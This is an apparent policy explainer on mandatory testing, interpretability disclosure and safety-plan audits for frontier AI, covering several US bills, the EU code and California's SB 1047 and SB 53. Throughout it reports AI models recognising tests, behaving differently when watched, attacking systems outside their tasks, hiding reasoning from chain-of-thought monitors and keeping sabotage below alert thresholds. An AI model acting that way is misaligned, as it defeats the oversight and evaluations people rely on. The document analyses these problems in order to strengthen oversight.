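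Using a bill's full title in a letter to a senator helps avoid confusion, because several bills have similar names. In July, Senator Mark Warner announced the Secure AI Development Act, which his office says would create a mandatory secure testing environment (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). King & Spalding notes that it would give the National Security Agency access to models but wouldn't require companies to wait for approval or fix what the tests found. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the testing programme in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models before selling them.

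A group of Senate negotiators went further in a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said on the day of his objection that he was still working on a catastrophic risk bill with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

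### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice explains how a signatory can comply. The company runs the tests itself and must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The company runs lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before putting the model on the European market.

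A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it wrote in advance. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The company makes that judgement first, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Warner's blocked bill | EU code of practice |
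|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company; licensed assessors review the largest companies' precautions | A federal board gets access to the model | The company and, with exceptions, outside evaluators |
| What they look for | Capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe | Left to the board's technical standards, in Roll Call's account | Capabilities and tendencies that could create large-scale risks |
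| When | Before decisions on release and internal use; assessor's report at least every six months | At least 45 days before release | At points during development, and in full before release in Europe |
| What a bad result triggers | A recommended fix; in an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model | Enforcement of the standards; Roll Call mentions no power to block release | The company must not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable; the Commission can intervene |

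Of the three, only the European code clearly provides for alignment tests. It lists loss of control among the risks that every signatory must assess, and gives deception and misalignment with human intent as possible causes. However, it requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a company could use the "and/or" to argue that capability tests are enough.

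The FRONTIER Act lists a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, but it requires the company to look for a "capability". A company could comply by testing whether its model can disable a monitor, without testing whether it tends to do so. An assessor might insist on testing for that tendency if the under secretary had approved a plan that included it.

Legislators have an understandable reason to prefer capability tests, since a model that breaks into a practice network once has proved that it can. Alignment tests are harder because a good result only means that the model didn't misbehave during the test, and it might still do so in a later one.

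### What 3,000 clean runs can rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs. If testers run it *n* times and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so this rate is roughly 3/*n*.

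After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 3 million clean runs.

A frontier company could probably afford 3 million runs of a short test, but it would have much more trouble making them independent. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, their 3,000 runs cover only 30 situations, and the bound is closer to 1 in 10. A report that gives the number of runs without the number of distinct scenarios can make a small test look large.

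Whether 1,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on the failure. A thousand false claims to have run a piece of code would be a nuisance, but a thousand attempts to break into other people's servers would be catastrophic for someone. Testers can't feasibly do enough ordinary test runs to give enough assurance against failures that serious, so they have to look for the conditions that make the behaviour likely. That is a reason to give them the deeper access that auditors need to investigate deception.

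All of this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

### When the model recognises the test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tried to measure evaluation awareness by asking models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and human judges reached 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is unfortunate because agents can do more harm.

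Models sometimes raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily do this. Anthropic's autumn 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure excludes any suspicions the model didn't state.

By February 2026 the problem was bad enough to stop an evaluation. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research began testing early versions of the model and found that it often said it was being tested. Apollo saw no new signs of misalignment, but it concluded that its tests could provide little evidence either way without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. A law that required only "an evaluation by a third party" would have made this honest decision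 awkward, because the company would have needed a finished report and could have gotten one from an evaluator with lower standards.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also reports causal evidence that the model acted covertly less often when it believed it was in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at noticing tests.

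A model that recognises tests can greatly weaken the 3/*n* bound. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The bound for real use rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which allows up to 10,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. If the model recognises every test, even 3 million clean runs give no bound for real use. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because it may have recognised other tests without mentioning them.

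Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they evidently recognised that they were being graded. A model has a reason to be honest if it expects testers to judge its honesty, but if it expects a score for hacking, it has a reason to get that score by any means available. A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test. Recognising a test can therefore distort results in either direction, and testers can't correct for this by assuming that the model always behaves somewhat worse outside tests.

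More realistic tests help, such as the coding audits that Anthropic researchers built from real system prompts and codebases, although most of these were still easier to recognise as tests than real work would be. Testers can also replay records of real use with personal details removed, or monitor how a model behaves in real situations after release. Monitoring after release comes too late to prevent the first failure, but it can catch later ones.

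Evaluators are fairly open about these weaknesses. Apollo Research argued in *We need a Science of Evals* (2024) that the field needed far more rigorous methods before anyone based important decisions on its results. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes continuing questions about the state of the science and the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

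### Testing models before anyone releases them

A rule that applies only before public release would have missed the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never released it. Warner's bill, as Roll Call describes it, has this gap. Its 45 days count back from a release, so the requirement would never apply if a company kept its best model for its own researchers. ARI's coalition made a better demand, asking for examination before models are deployed "both internally and externally".

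The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and its emergency power would extend to models that are only used internally. The bill would also require any loss of control over a frontier model to be reported within 72 hours, while California requires a report only if someone has died or been injured. But OpenAI detected irregular activity in May and disclosed the breach in July, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the whole episode was over.

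Small failure rates matter inside companies too, because companies run many agents at once. About 1,200 agents found the message board in OpenAI's test. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to break out, the chance that at least one would try is about 70%. But the agents weren't independent, since they left each other messages, and one agent's discovery could lead hundreds of others to join in. Testing a single agent 3,000 times would have missed these interactions.

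Requiring tests before internal use can't remove all the risk, because testing a model means running it, and the break-in happened during a test. But a company can run early tests on machines with no internet connection, and it can try to break that isolation before putting a capable model inside. It can then add access in stages.

Companies would rightly object that they produce new versions of a model constantly during training, and that fully evaluating each one would halt research. The European code takes a sensible approach, with quick automated tests at set points and a full evaluation later. A good time for the full evaluation is before a model gets access to the open internet, the company's own code or other models' training without a person approving each action. Such a model can do a great deal of damage whether or not customers can buy it.

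### The government's own tester

The US Commerce Department has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly called CAISI. It would be well suited to run mandatory tests because it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill for its next contract.

It is less certain that the centre could handle the work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the centre before release. Under the proposal, the centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluation ran past its deadline. The paper concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A company might even benefit if the centre were overworked, because the company could truthfully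 announce that it had submitted its model to the government and nobody had objected.

Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up every model for months, or the agency could delay models from companies the administration disliked. A fairer rule would keep the deadline and extend it only when the company is slow to provide access or the tester needs time to investigate a specific problem it has found.

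The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article relies on unnamed sources, and an informal reporting line doesn't prove that anyone has changed a result. But it does give people a reason to wonder whether someone might, since an administration may want good results for American companies competing with China, or a bad result for a company it is in a dispute with.

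Five Democratic senators had complained about federal reviews even earlier. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes their August letter, which criticised the administration's "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards for judging them. As members of the opposition, the senators had an interest in finding fault, but their complaint about standards is easy to act on. An agency can publish its methods and its criteria for a bad result before it tests a model, which leaves it much less room to favour anyone afterwards.

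The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private assessors, which reduces the White House's influence over individual findings. It also lets each company choose its own assessor. An assessor that approves a model with inadequate safeguards can lose its licence, so it has some incentive to be strict, although the bill protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If the agency assigned assessors from the licensed list, they would no longer have an incentive to please the companies they assess in order to be hired. Sending each report to the relevant congressional committees at the same time as the Commerce Department would make it harder for a future administration to suppress one.

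### Writing a mandate that can outlast its tests

Today's safety tests are weak, so one could reasonably argue that a law shouldn't require them yet. Many harmlessness benchmarks, for example, turned out to measure mostly general ability. If a law named specific tests, companies would spend their time passing those tests even after researchers had found better ones, and Congress might take a decade to update the list.

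This is a good argument against naming tests in a statute, but the leading proposals mostly avoid doing so. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor must explain how its methods will keep pace with new models, and the under secretary must revoke its licence if those methods become obsolete. Warner's July bill would have a board reassess the tests periodically. The bill also defines a frontier model by what the model can do, as King & Spalding note, so it would cover a dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train.

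The FRONTIER Act is weaker on that point because the under secretary can raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but can't lower it. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them.

A more serious objection is that a mandatory test will produce false reassurance. A company could advertise that its model had passed a federal safety test, when the test had shown only that the model didn't misbehave in 30 artificial situations that it may have recognised as tests. The answer is to treat good and bad results differently. Because a clean result is weak evidence of safety, for the reasons above, it shouldn't earn a company a certificate or protection from lawsuits. But if a model breaks out of its test environment even once, that is much stronger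 evidence of a problem, however few tests were run, and the developer should have to find out why it happened before going further.

If bad results have consequences, companies also have a motive to train on the test scenarios until the bad results go away, without fixing their cause. Testers should therefore keep some scenarios secret and use new ones for a retest. Outsiders can't check secret scenarios, but testers can publish each set once they stop using it.

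Delaying a release by two months could cost a large company a great deal of money, and some alarms will be false. The company should be able to appeal quickly to somebody outside the agency, which would also partly meet Cruz's request for independent judges.

A constituent could send the following to a member of Congress who is drafting or reintroducing a testing bill:

> Please require every developer of frontier AI models to have each model tested by people the developer did not choose, before releasing it, using it with access to the open internet, or letting it change important systems without a person approving each action. The law should require the tests to examine what serious harm the model can do when someone tries to make it, and whether it deceives people, evades oversight or exceeds its permissions when it has the chance. The agency in charge should decide which test methods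 to accept, publish them, review them at least once a year, and accept a new method from anyone who shows that it finds known faults more reliably. It should also be able to raise or lower the threshold for which models the law covers. Each report should give the number of runs and of distinct scenarios, the highest failure rate that the results cannot rule out, and the evidence on whether the model recognised the tests. Testers should be free to report an inconclusive result, and the company should not be able to count that as a pass. If a model escapes its test environment or sabotages its monitoring, the company should not release it or widen its internal use until the company has explained the cause and the model has passed new tests that the company has not seen. The company should be able to appeal quickly to an independent judge. Congress should receive the full results on the same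 day as the administration, in confidence where necessary.

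## Disclosing what is known about a model's internal workings

A model that recognises a test can behave well during it even if it would behave badly elsewhere, so researchers also look for evidence inside the model. AI companies do some of this work before releasing a model and publish some of their findings. Legislators who want more of this evidence could require developers to disclose what they examined, what methods they used, how often those methods work and what they found. No company could comply with a broader requirement to explain how its models decide.

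### Finding, tracing and changing features

At each layer, a model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely means anything by itself, because a model represents far more concepts than a layer has activations and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call these concepts features and try to recover them from the activations.

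One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations a large model produces as it reads a great deal of text. It converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Under this pressure, single entries often come to match something recognisable, such as a city or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers work out what an entry stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

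Researchers trace features through a computation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to the answer, Austin. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

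The swap is much better evidence than a label on a feature, because the explanation correctly predicted the result of an experiment. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those prompts were short. An agent's decision to break into a server may depend on hundreds of pages of text.

Newer tools try to give faster readings. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a new version of a tool built on Jacobians, which are tables of how much a small change in each activation would change what the model computes later. Averaging these tables over many positions in a text gives one table for each layer, which is used to convert the layer's activations into a list of words for the concepts the model is representing there. Because some positions give very noisy tables, the new version sorts the activations into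 groups and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The researchers ask readers to treat the result as they would a colleague's preliminary experiment.

Another new tool describes a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of some activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilds, so the description has to carry information about the activations. However, training doesn't reward the description for being true, and a phrase might help the second copy for reasons that have little to do with what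 it means to a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

### Why the leading teams changed course

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's activations into readable features. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including kinds that hadn't appeared in training. A simple probe on the raw activations did better than one on the autoencoder's features, especially on unfamiliar requests. The conversion had evidently lost some of the information needed for the task, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

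By December 2025 the team had changed its whole strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Its long-term aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but it now favours work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its priorities include catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of incidents.

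Simple probes also have limits. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) warned that a probe trained on artificial examples might fail on a model's own misbehaviour, as the lie-detection probes later did on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Anthropic did not then think such monitors were reliable enough for models in everyday use. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that probes were being used in Gemini to detect misuse by customers. That is probably easier than detecting deception by the model, because a company can collect plenty of real harmful requests to train probes on but has very few confirmed cases of a model deceiving it unprompted.

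Two of the field's leading teams have therefore stopped treating a full explanation of a model as their main goal. Companies couldn't comply with a law that required such an explanation, because their own specialists can't produce one.

### What companies have reported

Partial findings can still be valuable, and Anthropic has published several. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists the methods it tried out as practical tools for investigating the model: attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their sentence-writing tool in the same audit. It revealed cases that an auditor reading only the transcripts would have missed, in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

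Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents with the tool investigated the model more successfully than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Every interpretability finding should come with results like these, because white-box tools have often been of little help in auditing games.

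A more worrying result came in April 2026, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested and the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. This doesn't prove the model had behaved well only because it recognised it was being tested, since suppressing part of a model's activity can disrupt other things too. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model.

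In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them. Clearer instructions might have solved much of the problem if the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do, but if it represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway, developers probably need to change what training rewards.

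The claim that the model was "aware" may rest on features connected with wrongdoing becoming active during the reckless actions. Those features might also become active whenever the model reads a rule, even one it then obeys, so their activity alone may not show awareness. To judge the finding, readers need to know how active the features were during harmless work, and whether suppressing or strengthening them changed the model's behavior. They would also want to know what Anthropic did in response.

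The same questions apply to a company's overall verdict on risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Such a judgement combines many kinds of evidence, and it would be stronger if it drew on internal checks that had caught known flaws than if it depended mostly on tests the model may have recognised as tests. Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, has sections on white-box findings and on the model's control over its chain of thought.

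In late 2025, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro with the 150 pages Anthropic published on Claude Opus 4.5. He complained that both companies sometimes mentioned a test, called it informative and withheld the results, though Google did so more. Google has one of the strongest interpretability teams in the world, so its short report doesn't mean it had little to disclose. How much the public learns depends largely on each company's habits, so there is good reason to require the same basic disclosures from all of them.

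OpenAI has published most on the chain of thought, which is easier to read than activations but also easier for a model to control.

### What a chain of thought reveals

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next fragment of text. On a long problem, it writes intermediate results into its chain of thought and reads them back. Part of the computation therefore passes through text that a person or a monitoring model can read.

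OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and final answers. A test of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave the model hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often asked the user for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some cases its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the replies as automated, whereas its actions alone might have suggested that it had mistaken them for consent.

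A model's chain of thought shows only part of its reasoning. The model doesn't need to write down anything it can work out within its layers, and what it does write may not be the real reason for its answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted Astra's answers, but the model's chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. A monitor reading the chain of thought would have had trouble detecting the influence.

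In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups published a paper on this problem, calling the chain of thought a fragile opportunity for safety. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can use it, publish the results in system cards and consider them when making decisions about training and release. OpenAI has since done much of this measuring and publishing. It has also released many of its tests for other developers to use and added results to the system cards of older models such as o3 and GPT-5.

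### How GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI tests monitors by giving them a record of what a model did and asking a question with a known answer. In some tests, experimenters plant a hint and ask whether it influenced the model. In others, they use maths problems with few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took. A third group uses tasks where experimenters can measure cheating directly. The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% gets 0.72, while one that flags everything gets zero because it clears no innocent cases.

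Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of chain of thought, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When it wrote more, much of the gap closed, though not in every test. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

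OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. A model could use this ability to hide things from a monitor. Earlier in 2026, models almost universally failed at this, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, and OpenAI found that encouraging. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so models should be compared on chains of similar length. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one test, experimenters asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. It filled its chain of thought with a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

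In a harder test, OpenAI told Astra to complete a normal coding task while secretly sabotaging the company's systems, for example by disabling monitoring. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. A highly sensitive monitor that read the full record, including the model's actions, caught nearly every attempt. Many false alarms are acceptable for that kind of monitor, but OpenAI's everyday system has to pick out the alarms urgent enough to page the security team. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that level of urgency.

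These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious misconduct flags and Sol received 73.

However, the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, where Astra leaves less evidence, so some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to catch. That probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since serious flags cover conduct such as deleting data without approval, which also shows up in a model's actions. A company that reports fewer flags should also say how much its monitor's ability to catch misconduct changed between the two models.

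OpenAI has been candid about the trend. Its *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from the results that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and the company is investigating monitors that read activations. It has also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card gives no figure for the limit. It is worth asking OpenAI for one, because without it an outsider can't tell whether the next model has crossed the limit.

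Anthropic has seen part of the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes methods for reading activations more urgent.

### What happens when training grades the reasoning

Penalising a model for saying in its chain of thought that it will cheat can teach it to hide its intention. Suppose a coding model writes "I'll edit the tests so that they pass" and then does so. If training penalises such sentences, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. In an experiment that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, a model whose chain of thought was put under strong enough pressure of this kind went on cheating but stopped revealing its intention, which made monitoring its chain of thought much less useful.

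Developers can also do this by accident, if a grader meant to score only the final answer receives the reasoning too. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that this had happened in some training runs for models already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to keep the chain of thought out of what graders receive, and is working on better ways to prevent such accidents.

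Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Disclosure ought to work as it did here. The company reported a fault and its evidence, and an outside researcher with no stake in the answer checked whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion.

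Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought took place. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the increase. A company could therefore truthfully say that it didn't train on the chain of thought and still release a model whose reasoning reveals much less than before. A disclosure law should also require companies to report the measurements.

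### Two draft clauses

The table applies the five questions from the start of this reference to the demand for an explanation and to a narrower demand. The narrower clause would require a developer to state whether it examined the model's internals before release, what method it used, what it found, how well the method worked on models with known planted flaws, and whether it trained on the chain of thought.

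| Question | "Explain how the model decides" | State the checks, their findings and their error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Would something in training, testing or oversight change? | Not necessarily; a general account of neural networks might do | Yes; the developer would need records of its checks and of what its graders received |
| Does the method work today? | No | Yes for the reporting, though the checks themselves make mistakes |
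| Can an outsider check compliance? | No; nobody has a standard for a complete explanation | In part; an auditor can repeat the planted-flaw tests and inspect the grading code |
| Could a company comply without becoming safer? | Yes, with a plausible story | Yes, by reporting truthfully that it examined nothing |
| What follows if it refuses? | Hard to say what would count as refusing | A missing answer is obvious, but the law has to set the penalty |

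The narrower clause is weakest on the fourth question, because a developer that examined nothing could say so. That answer would still help a customer choosing between two models or a legislator deciding whether to make the checks compulsory, and few companies would want to give it while a competitor published a long list. But disclosure alone won't make a company look inside its models if it is determined not to.

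Another objection is that disclosure would reward attractive findings over reliable ones. A company under pressure to report something will be tempted to publish a fluent sentence about what a model was "thinking" instead of a table of false alarms, because it makes a better story. A striking finding can also arise by chance. Suppose researchers run 20 independent checks on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a striking but false result. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that result, readers can't tell it from a real discovery.

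The public can demand that companies list every method they tried for examining a model's internal workings, including those that found nothing, and report each method's record on flaws planted deliberately to test it. A method that finds planted flaws may still miss ones that arise naturally, but the record would expose a method that never finds flaws or that flags every model as flawed.

Scores need an explanation too. When OpenAI's monitors read only actions and outputs, they were better at judging Astra than at judging GPT-5.6 Sol. On one test, they did better because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily. OpenAI deserves credit for explaining this, because the score alone would have misled readers.

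Companies may also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets, but this objection is weak for most of the narrower clause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code, and OpenAI published many of its monitorability tests and disclosed which models' reasoning it had graded by mistake. A competitor can't learn how to build a better model from an error rate on planted flaws. Companies have a stronger case for withholding raw chains of thought, since competitors can train their own models on them, but the clause doesn't require companies to disclose those.

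Security is a more serious worry, because later models may learn how to evade a monitor from a detailed account in their training data. As with the log of a break-in, the developer can give the details to a government agency in confidence and publish only how often the model succeeded. Outside evaluators need more than the published version. Apollo Research had access to Astra's chain of thought for only two days and no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it couldn't compare how often the two models mentioned being tested in their reasoning.

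A constituent could send the following to a legislator. A business customer could put the numbered questions to an AI company directly.

> Please require every developer of a frontier model to publish answers to the following questions before it releases the model or puts it into wide use inside the company, and to correct them within 30 days of finding a mistake. (1) Did you examine the model's internal activity before release? List every method you tried and the version you examined. (2) What did you find, including negative and unclear results, and what did you change because of it? (3) When you tested each method on models with known planted flaws and on models without them, how many flaws did it miss and how many false alarms did it raise? (4) Did any grader used in training receive or score the model's chain of thought, on purpose or by accident? If so, in what share of the training?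 (5) How much known misbehaviour could a monitor catch from the chain of thought alone, and from the full record? How does this compare with your previous model, and what result would stop a release? If a detail would help someone evade the developer's monitoring, the developer may give it to the responsible agency in confidence, but should say publicly that it has done so. The law should penalise knowingly false answers, but it should not require a complete explanation of how the model works, because nobody can yet provide one.

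## Published safety plans and audits, from California's bills to the White House accord

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. Disclosure rules cover what a developer did with a model it has already built, but a framework commits the developer in advance, and an auditor can then check whether it did what it promised. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that required both a plan and an annual audit, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted a requirement for the plan alone. In September 2026 six AI companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, although no federal law requires them to.

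### The audits California gave up

SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters. From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were doing so. The auditor would have listed any violations and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to ensure it. The company would have published a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version.

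Mission Local reports that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection, which isn't an argument against audits, was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

Since the Hugging Face break-in, some of the bill's supporters have argued that the veto delayed AI regulation in California. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which backed the bill, told Mission Local that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

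It is hard to know whether an audit would have prevented the break-in. An annual audit might have come months too early or too late, and the first auditors would have had little experience. But the bill would have required them to judge whether safety staff had any real power, which would have given them a reason to look for ignored warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

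### A plan without an auditor

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures model weights and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

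The plan is legally binding. A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it departs from its own framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. A false statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

However, the law largely lets the company decide what goes in its plan. For example, the plan must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but a company could meet this requirement by writing "we use them when we judge it helpful." Legislators dropped the bill's audit requirement before the final vote, so the attorney general may never learn that a company has broken its plan.

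The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises twelve tests for each model and skips one, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs two. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the first tested its model more thoroughly. A careful lawyer would advise both to write vaguer plans next year. The fine may not worry them much. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, and a $1 million fine is less than one two-millionth of that. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety plan would probably hurt it more.

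The best case for SB 53's approach is in the Carnegie report of November 2026, in which Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Their answer is "trust but verify". The state trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and publish the supporting evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

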